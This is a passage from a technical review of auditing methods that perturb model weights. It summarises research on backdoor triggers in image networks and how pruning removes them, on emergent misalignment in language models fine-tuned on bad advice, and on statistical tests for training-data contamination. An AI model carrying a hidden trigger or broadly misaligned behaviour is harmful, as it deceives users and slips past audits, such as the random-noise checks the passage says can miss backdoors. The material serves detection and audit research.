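With half its weights pruned, Mistral predicted text almost as well as before but chose the stereotype far more often than chance. This fits the idea that a simple association can outlast the model's training to answer "unknown". But the other two models showed no such effect at 50% pruning, even though their perplexity suffered more. At 70%, Gemma's score is no higher than chance, so Rath and Maliakkal's description of the increase as amplified bias is too strong there.

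### Hidden triggers in image networks

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and usually relabels them as a chosen target class. The trained network classifies normal images correctly but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target class. An ordinary test set won't reveal this, because none of its images contain the trigger.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that backdoored networks were unusually sensitive to a certain disturbance, even on normal images. They multiplied each unit's incoming weights $w$ and its bias $b$ by separate factors close to 1, so that its output became

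$$h = \phi\big((1+\delta)\,w^\top x + (1+\xi)\,b\big), \qquad |\delta|,\,|\xi| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the unit's input, $\phi$ is its activation function, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Wu and Wang searched for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that most increased the loss on clean images, rather than choosing them at random.

One experiment compared a clean 18-layer residual network with two backdoored ones, all trained on CIFAR-10. At the same limit on weight perturbation, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They assigned most of the images they got wrong to the attacker's target class, even though no trigger was present.

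Wu and Wang's explanation is that some units respond to the trigger and stay inactive on normal images. Suppose such a unit's weighted inputs add up to 5 on a normal image and its bias is −5.9. The sum is −0.9, so the unit outputs zero. Increasing the weights by 10% and shrinking the bias by 10% gives 5.5 − 5.31 = 0.19, which activates the unit. Random changes within the same limits would activate it only about 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor needed three such units at once, the chance would be about 4 in a million. An auditor who adds random weight noise could therefore easily miss a backdoor that a targeted search would find.

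They also used this sensitivity to repair networks, by pruning units so that the network stays accurate on clean images and becomes less sensitive to the worst-case disturbance. With only 500 clean images, this method reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points.

*Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that triggers can also be very robust to pruning. The researchers removed the smallest weights of backdoored networks in rounds and retrained on the poisoned data between rounds. Normal accuracy and the backdoor both survived the removal of up to about 90% of the weights. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with more than 99% of the weights removed, accuracy on clean images was 11.4%, close to guessing, but the network still assigned 94.5% of images with the trigger to the target class.

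These two figures don't prove that the pruned network still recognized the trigger, because a network that put every image in the target class would score 10% and 100%. Reconstructing the trigger from the pruned network gives stronger evidence. For three kinds of trigger, these reconstructions succeeded as attacks 91% to 99.8% of the time, while reconstructions from the unpruned networks succeeded 10% to 71% of the time. The retraining may have helped the trigger survive, because the poisoned images reinforced it after every round.

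Chen and colleagues did not overturn the earlier result, because the two studies measured different things. Wu and Wang measured how easily a targeted disturbance spoils the network's answers on normal images. Chen and colleagues measured how long the response to the trigger survives as small weights are removed. A backdoor can make normal answers fragile and still survive this kind of pruning, although removing the right units nearly eliminated it.

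### Harmful advice on one topic or on all

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers in one field can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may express violent or hateful views in response to an ordinary question. Soligo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) asked why models learn this broad behavior when the narrow one would be enough to fit the training data.

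After ordinary fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other topics did not solve the problem. The model still gave misaligned answers to general questions when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With the bad advice diluted enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

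Soligo and colleagues managed to train a narrow version by adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other topics. It gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. They could then compare a general and a narrow solution that both fit the medical data. They trained three such pairs: one with a steering vector (a list of numbers added to the activations in one layer), one with a small adapter, and one with a larger adapter.

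In each pair, they disturbed only the numbers that fine-tuning had added:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\;x + \epsilon\,y, \qquad y \perp x.$$

Here $x$ is the trained vector or adapter matrix, $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, and $\epsilon$ is the noise level. If $y$ is as long as $x$, the total length stays the same. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, for instance, the result is $0.8x + 0.6y$. At any given noise level, the loss on the bad medical advice rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one, in all three pairs.

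When Soligo and colleagues rescaled each solution to its best size, the general one also had a lower loss on the medical training data and typically needed smaller weights to reach it. When they continued training the narrow solution without the penalty, the model went back to misbehaving on general questions.

These results match the prediction from description length, but the noise result has other possible explanations. The noise grows with the size of $x$, so if the narrow solution has larger weights, the same $\epsilon$ moves them farther. The penalty also kept the narrow solution from settling at a minimum of the medical loss alone, whereas the general solution was trained to reduce only that loss.

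The lower loss of the general solution is puzzling, since a narrow model could in principle give the same medical answers. One possibility is that the condition "if the question is medical" sometimes fails, and each failure adds a lot to the loss. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the narrow model gives 95% of them a probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.001, its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its loss is also higher, at 0.83. However, language models recognize medical questions easily, so it isn't obvious why the condition would fail as often as 5% of the time.

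The model that misbehaves on every kind of question was more robust to noise than the one that misbehaves only on medical questions. This is troubling for an auditor, because the noise test would have rated the broadly misbehaving model as the better one. In these experiments, as in those with simple visual cues, broader and simpler learned behaviors were more robust, whether or not anyone wanted them.

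Even the general solution affects answers to some prompts more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful data and tested them on 822 prompts. The less a prompt resembled the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, so this figure overstates the relationship for single prompts.

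Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also looked for a single direction in the activations that represents misalignment. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). So a test that detects broad misalignment learned from one dataset may miss it when it was learned from another.

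*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as brittle in how it responds to further training data, which doesn't conflict with robustness to weight noise. A few good examples seemed to remove the misbehavior almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

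When Soligo and colleagues used a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions and appeared to have learned only the narrow behavior. Scaling up the weight changes from fine-tuning, a simpler disturbance than adding noise, brought out the general misbehavior. With a strong enough penalty, the same scaling did not produce it. An auditor who has both the original and fine-tuned models can run this test without the training data, because subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the changes to scale.

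## From a sensitivity score to an audit finding: comparison models and error rates

Suppose an auditor adds noise to a language model's weights, and its loss rises by 0.30 on a set of test questions that it is suspected of having trained on. Whether that increase is large depends on how much the same noise would raise the loss of a similar model that was not trained on the questions. In this section, memorization means a lasting effect of training on particular examples, measured by comparing them with matched examples that the model was not trained on.

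### What else moves the score

In earlier experiments, width, batch normalization and task difficulty all changed robustness even though memorization did not differ. In language models, the learning rate has a large effect. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) reports the effect of rounding the weights of public checkpoints from several training runs. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage from four-bit rounding rose early in training and stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply when the developers began to lower the learning rate, as developers usually do at the end of training.

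Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate at different points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens. Rounding did about the same damage to all the resulting models. Higher learning rates made models more robust to rounding, even when their losses before rounding were similar. Stronger weight decay also made them more robust, but by less. But in image classifiers, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that weight decay often led to sharper minima, so an auditor can't correct for weight decay by always adjusting the score in the same direction.

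Training length can matter too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in the models trained longer, although those models were better before the noise. This seems to conflict with the 160-million-weight result, but the learning-rate schedules differed. In the models that became more fragile with longer training, the learning rate fell gradually over most of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also saw rounding damage increase with training length under that kind of schedule, but it grew more slowly or not at all when the learning rate stayed constant and fell only at the end.

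The choice of training algorithm can also affect how much a model is harmed by changes to its weights. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained with two algorithms, Muon and AdamW. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss. But once the models had trained on enough data, the Muon models had a worse trade-off during fine-tuning between learning the new task and forgetting old material. Fine-tuning is a more structured change than random noise, but this is another case where changing the weights did more harm to the model with the lower pretraining loss.

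### A design that isolates exposure

The best comparison is with a reference model that has the same architecture and training recipe but never saw the suspected questions. The auditor also needs matched questions that neither model saw. The hypothetical figures below show the rise in loss under the same noise.

| | Suspected questions | Matched unseen questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
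| Clean reference model | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The audited model looks much more sensitive than the clean model on the suspected questions (0.30 compared with 0.21), but it is also more sensitive on the unseen ones (0.22 compared with 0.15). The difference between suspected and unseen questions is 0.08 in the audited model and 0.06 in the clean model, which leaves only 0.02 as a possible effect of exposure. Even that disappears if the auditor uses ratios, since 0.30/0.22 is 1.36 and 0.21/0.15 is 1.40. The auditor therefore has to choose between differences and ratios before seeing the result, preferably by checking which varies less among clean models.

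Few real models come with such a comparison model. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of language models for this kind of research, with 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The two models in a pair were trained in the same way, except that one model's training data also included inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear between zero and 256 times, and the texts with zero copies serve as matched unseen examples.

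Random assignment avoids a flaw in an earlier benchmark, which compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cut-off. A detector could do well on that benchmark by recognizing how recent an article was. Wei and colleagues also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts from the ordinary training data, so that texts assigned zero copies would not appear there either.

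The auditor should also use several noise sizes. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines sharpness with a second measure, such as the overall size of the weights. It compares pairs of networks in which one scores lower on both measures, and counts how often that network has the larger gap between training and test loss. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. For 18-layer residual networks without batch normalization, the error rate was 49.5% when sharpness was the Hessian trace, which measures sensitivity to tiny weight changes. It was 3.4% when sharpness was measured with random noise half as large as each weight.

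Combining networks of four architectures raised the error rate for large noise to 29.9%. The error rate fell to 2.1% when Cheng and colleagues replaced the size of the weights with the size of the network's class scores. This is some of the best evidence that a perturbation score can work across architectures, provided the auditor adds a second measurement. However, the method leaves pairs undecided when the two measures disagree, and its error rate was still 31.3% on one type of wide residual network. Larger class scores also increase the loss on wrong answers, so they can widen the gap in loss without any change in accuracy.

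The auditor also needs to repeat the random draws at each noise size. For the earlier example network with one sharp direction, averaging 20 draws would cut the standard error of the rise in loss from 0.71 to 0.16. Using the same draws for suspected and unseen questions makes the comparison more precise, because variation that affects both cancels out. But more draws on one reference model only make the estimate for that model more precise. To learn how much clean models differ, the auditor needs several that were trained separately.

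Finally, the auditor should choose the noise size and cut-off on one set of models and measure error rates on another. Choosing the settings that work best on the test models makes the measured error rates too low.

### A test case: the weight-spectrum study

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, shows how much a score's accuracy can depend on what varies between the models. The score doesn't involve disturbing the weights, but it has a similar purpose, which is to predict test accuracy from the weights alone. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, Loftus computed the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/m$ and measured how far the largest tenth spread out. The usual formula for this tail index is

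$$\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_c}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ are the largest eigenvalues and $\lambda_c$ is the cut-off they exceed. With a cut-off of 1, eigenvalues of 8, 4 and 2 give an index of 0.72, while 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1 give 3.9. A low index means that a few directions dominate. Loftus argues that learning a general rule changes the weights mainly in a few directions, while memorizing random labels spreads the changes over many.

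In the main experiment, Loftus trained a small network on MNIST with 21 different fractions of random labels, from none to all, and averaged three runs for each. Loftus then fitted a straight line to 20 of the fractions and used it to predict test accuracy for the remaining one. A second experiment used only correct labels and varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in test accuracy that the predictions explained.

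| What varied | Settings | Tail index | Best measure of weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of random labels | 21 | 0.984 | 0.149 |
| Training recipe, with correct labels | 180 | 0.167 | 0.219 |

The relation between the tail index and accuracy almost disappeared when the training recipe varied. $R^2$ fell from 0.984 to 0.167, which raised the typical prediction error from about 13% to about 91% of the standard deviation in accuracy. The size of the weights did slightly better than the tail index, but neither measure was very useful.

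The contrast is partly due to the range of accuracies. Accuracy ranged from about 98% down to chance with different fractions of random labels, but only from 91.1% to 98.6% with different recipes. Small differences are harder to explain, and the prediction errors may have been similar in percentage points in both cases. However, the tail index was also a weak predictor on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%.

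Every network in the second experiment had correct labels, so Loftus did not test whether the index can detect random labels when the training recipe also varies. It might, if random labels change the index much more than the recipe does. A high index could indicate memorization, but it could also mean that training had hardly changed the layer. In the first layer of the MNIST network, the index was 6.5 before training, 3.5 after training on random labels and 2.1 after training on true ones. Loftus could still distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels when comparing them at the same training loss, which is another reason to use matched reference models.

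With a fixed recipe, the index also worked on real labelling mistakes. Loftus calibrated a detector on artificial label noise in CIFAR-10, then applied it to labels from human annotators. It estimated an error rate of about 9% to within 3 percentage points, and one of about 40% to within 9. A developer who retrains the same network on new batches of data could use such a detector to check label quality. For an unknown model, an auditor would first have to measure how much the index varies among clean models with plausible recipes.

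### Building a valid null distribution

A null distribution is the distribution of scores that a test would give if there were no memorization to find. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, developed exact ways to construct one for image generators that may copy their training images. Their test for a whole model also suits weight noise, if someone randomly split a pool of examples into a training group and a held-out group:

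1. Perturb the model's weights and measure the rise in loss on each example.
2. Subtract the average rise in the held-out group from the average rise in the training group.
3. Shuffle the group labels at random and repeat the subtraction. Do this $B$ times.
4. Count the number of shuffles, $b$, that give a difference at least as large as the real one, and calculate $p = (1+b)/(1+B)$.

If training on an example had no effect, the real labels would be one more random shuffle. A result of $p \le 0.05$ would then occur at most 5% of the time, whatever score the auditor uses. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.005.

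The guarantee depends on the split being random. If the suspected questions are older or harder than the unseen ones, a clean model can easily fail the test. A benchmark's maker could create a suitable split without the model developer's help by publishing a random half of the questions and keeping the rest private.

Majhi and Bagchi tested 24 generators that copied almost nothing. An older test flagged ten of them because it counts samples unusually close to the training images as evidence of copying. But very typical images are close to most real images, including ones the generator never saw. In one simulation, the older test indicated strong copying by a generator that had no access to the training set, while the shuffling test gave $p = 0.91$.

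Even with a valid null distribution, a positive result does not necessarily show that a model copied its training data. When Majhi and Bagchi used the shuffling test to ask whether samples were closer to training images than to held-out ones, it still flagged seven of the 24 generators. Those seven depended on their particular training images but were not copying them, and counting only near-duplicates flagged no generators. Similarly, a significant weight-noise result would show that training on the examples had a detectable effect on the model, but not that the model could recite them.

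For a single image, there are no group labels to shuffle. Majhi and Bagchi instead ranked its score against the scores of $N$ control images that the generator had not memorized:

$$p = \frac{1+b}{N+1},$$

where $b$ is the number of controls that score at least as high. The controls must go through the same procedure as the suspected image, and two natural shortcuts break this rule.

One shortcut is to test whether images generated from a caption resemble the original image more than they resemble random images. They usually do, because the caption describes the original, so this test produced 596 false findings among 2,365 controls. The other shortcut is to build the null distribution by mixing single generated images from many different captions. This averages out the differences between captions and made the distribution about three times too narrow. An auditor would make a similar mistake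 by treating 100 noise draws on one clean model as 100 clean models.

Checking many items also requires a correction for chance findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the $M$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $kq/M$, and accepts the first $k$ items. On average, the share of false findings among the accepted items should then be at most $q$. Majhi and Bagchi tested 61 suspected images with $q = 0.05$. With 61 controls, $p$ can't be lower than 1/62, so the method accepts either no images or at least 20. Using 300 controls lowered that minimum to five, and the number of accepted images rose from 32 to 36.

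The same ranking works for whole models, with separately trained clean models as the controls. Reaching $p = 0.05$ takes at least 19 controls, and $p = 0.01$ takes at least 99. Training that many is practical for small image classifiers but takes far too much compute for large language models, where comparing examples within one model is more realistic.

### Inserted data as ground truth

To measure a test's error rates, researchers need to know whether the model trained on each example, and the Hubble models provide such examples. The table shows the AUC of two tests that use only the probabilities a model assigns to text. The examples are questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the model is the Hubble model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. Min-K%++ is a variant of the Min-k% test that adjusts for how uncertain the model is about each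 token.

| Copies in the training data | Loss | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.0% |
| 4 | 62.8% | 73.1% |
| 16 | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| 64 | 100% | 99.4% |
| 256 | 100% | 98.6% |

A detector's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of copies. These tests do not perturb the weights, but running a weight-noise test on the same questions would show whether it adds information.

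A model can be trained on a text without memorizing it. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter caused more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. A test that fails to flag texts inserted early has missed contamination, but it may still be correct as a test of memorization. Before counting a test's errors, the researcher has to decide whether it should detect contamination or memorization.

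Developers could create similar ground truth in their own models. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose inserting some test questions a known number of times, while holding others out. A detector's score $s$ on these questions can then be converted into a probability of contamination,

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

by fitting just two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The detector could equally be a weight-noise test. In their simulations with the Hubble models, about ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate a simple detector.

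They used these probabilities to correct inflated benchmark scores by giving less weight to questions the model had probably seen. When 30% of the MMLU questions were heavily duplicated in the training data, the uncorrected score was typically wrong by 13.1 points, and reweighting reduced the error to 6.4 points. The error fell to 1.8 points when they also used another language model to estimate how the model would have answered the leaked questions without having seen them.

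The correction was much less accurate when the leaked questions were also the hardest. In that case, reweighting only reduced the error from 29.2 to 22.3 points, because removing hard questions makes the rest of the test too easy. The simulations covered only exact copies, so the calibration may not hold for paraphrased questions. The method also needs the developer's cooperation during training, so it can't help with a finished model.

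### Base rates

Even a test with known error rates can be wrong most of the time when it flags a model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are contaminated, and a test detects 90% of contaminated models but also flags 10% of clean ones. It will flag 45 contaminated models and 95 clean ones, so only 32% of its positive findings are right. In general, the share that is right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f},$$

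where $\pi$ is the share of models that are contaminated, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Detecting every contaminated model would raise the share only to 34%. Cutting false alarms to 1% would raise it to 83%.

Differences in training recipes can greatly reduce the share of positive findings that are correct. An auditor might set the cut-off using models whose training ended at a high learning rate. If 30% of the clean models under audit exceed that cut-off because their learning rates fell further, only 14% of the positive findings will be correct.

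Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes many models. If a test flags none of 20 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

Current weight-noise tests are far weaker on single passages than the test in this example. On one Pythia model, such a test had a 7.2% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. At those rates, a positive result would raise the probability that a passage was in the training data only from 5% to 7%.

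The test with 10% false alarms could still be very useful for deciding which models to inspect. Inspecting the 140 flagged models would find 45 of the 50 contaminated ones, while inspecting 140 models at random would find about seven. A false alarm in this use means some extra work, but a false alarm that leads to a public accusation harms a developer who did nothing wrong. Even with 1% false alarms, about one in six accused models would be clean.

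A second test can make up much of the difference if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it also has 90% detection and 10% false alarms, 81% of the models that fail both tests will be contaminated. But two perturbation tests are unlikely to be independent. In the experiments of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, rounding damage and the Hessian trace both rose when the learning rate fell, so a clean model with a low final learning rate might fail both a rounding test and a weight-noise test. A better second test would not perturb the weights. For example, it could compare the model's accuracy on the suspected benchmark with its accuracy on newly written questions of the same difficulty.
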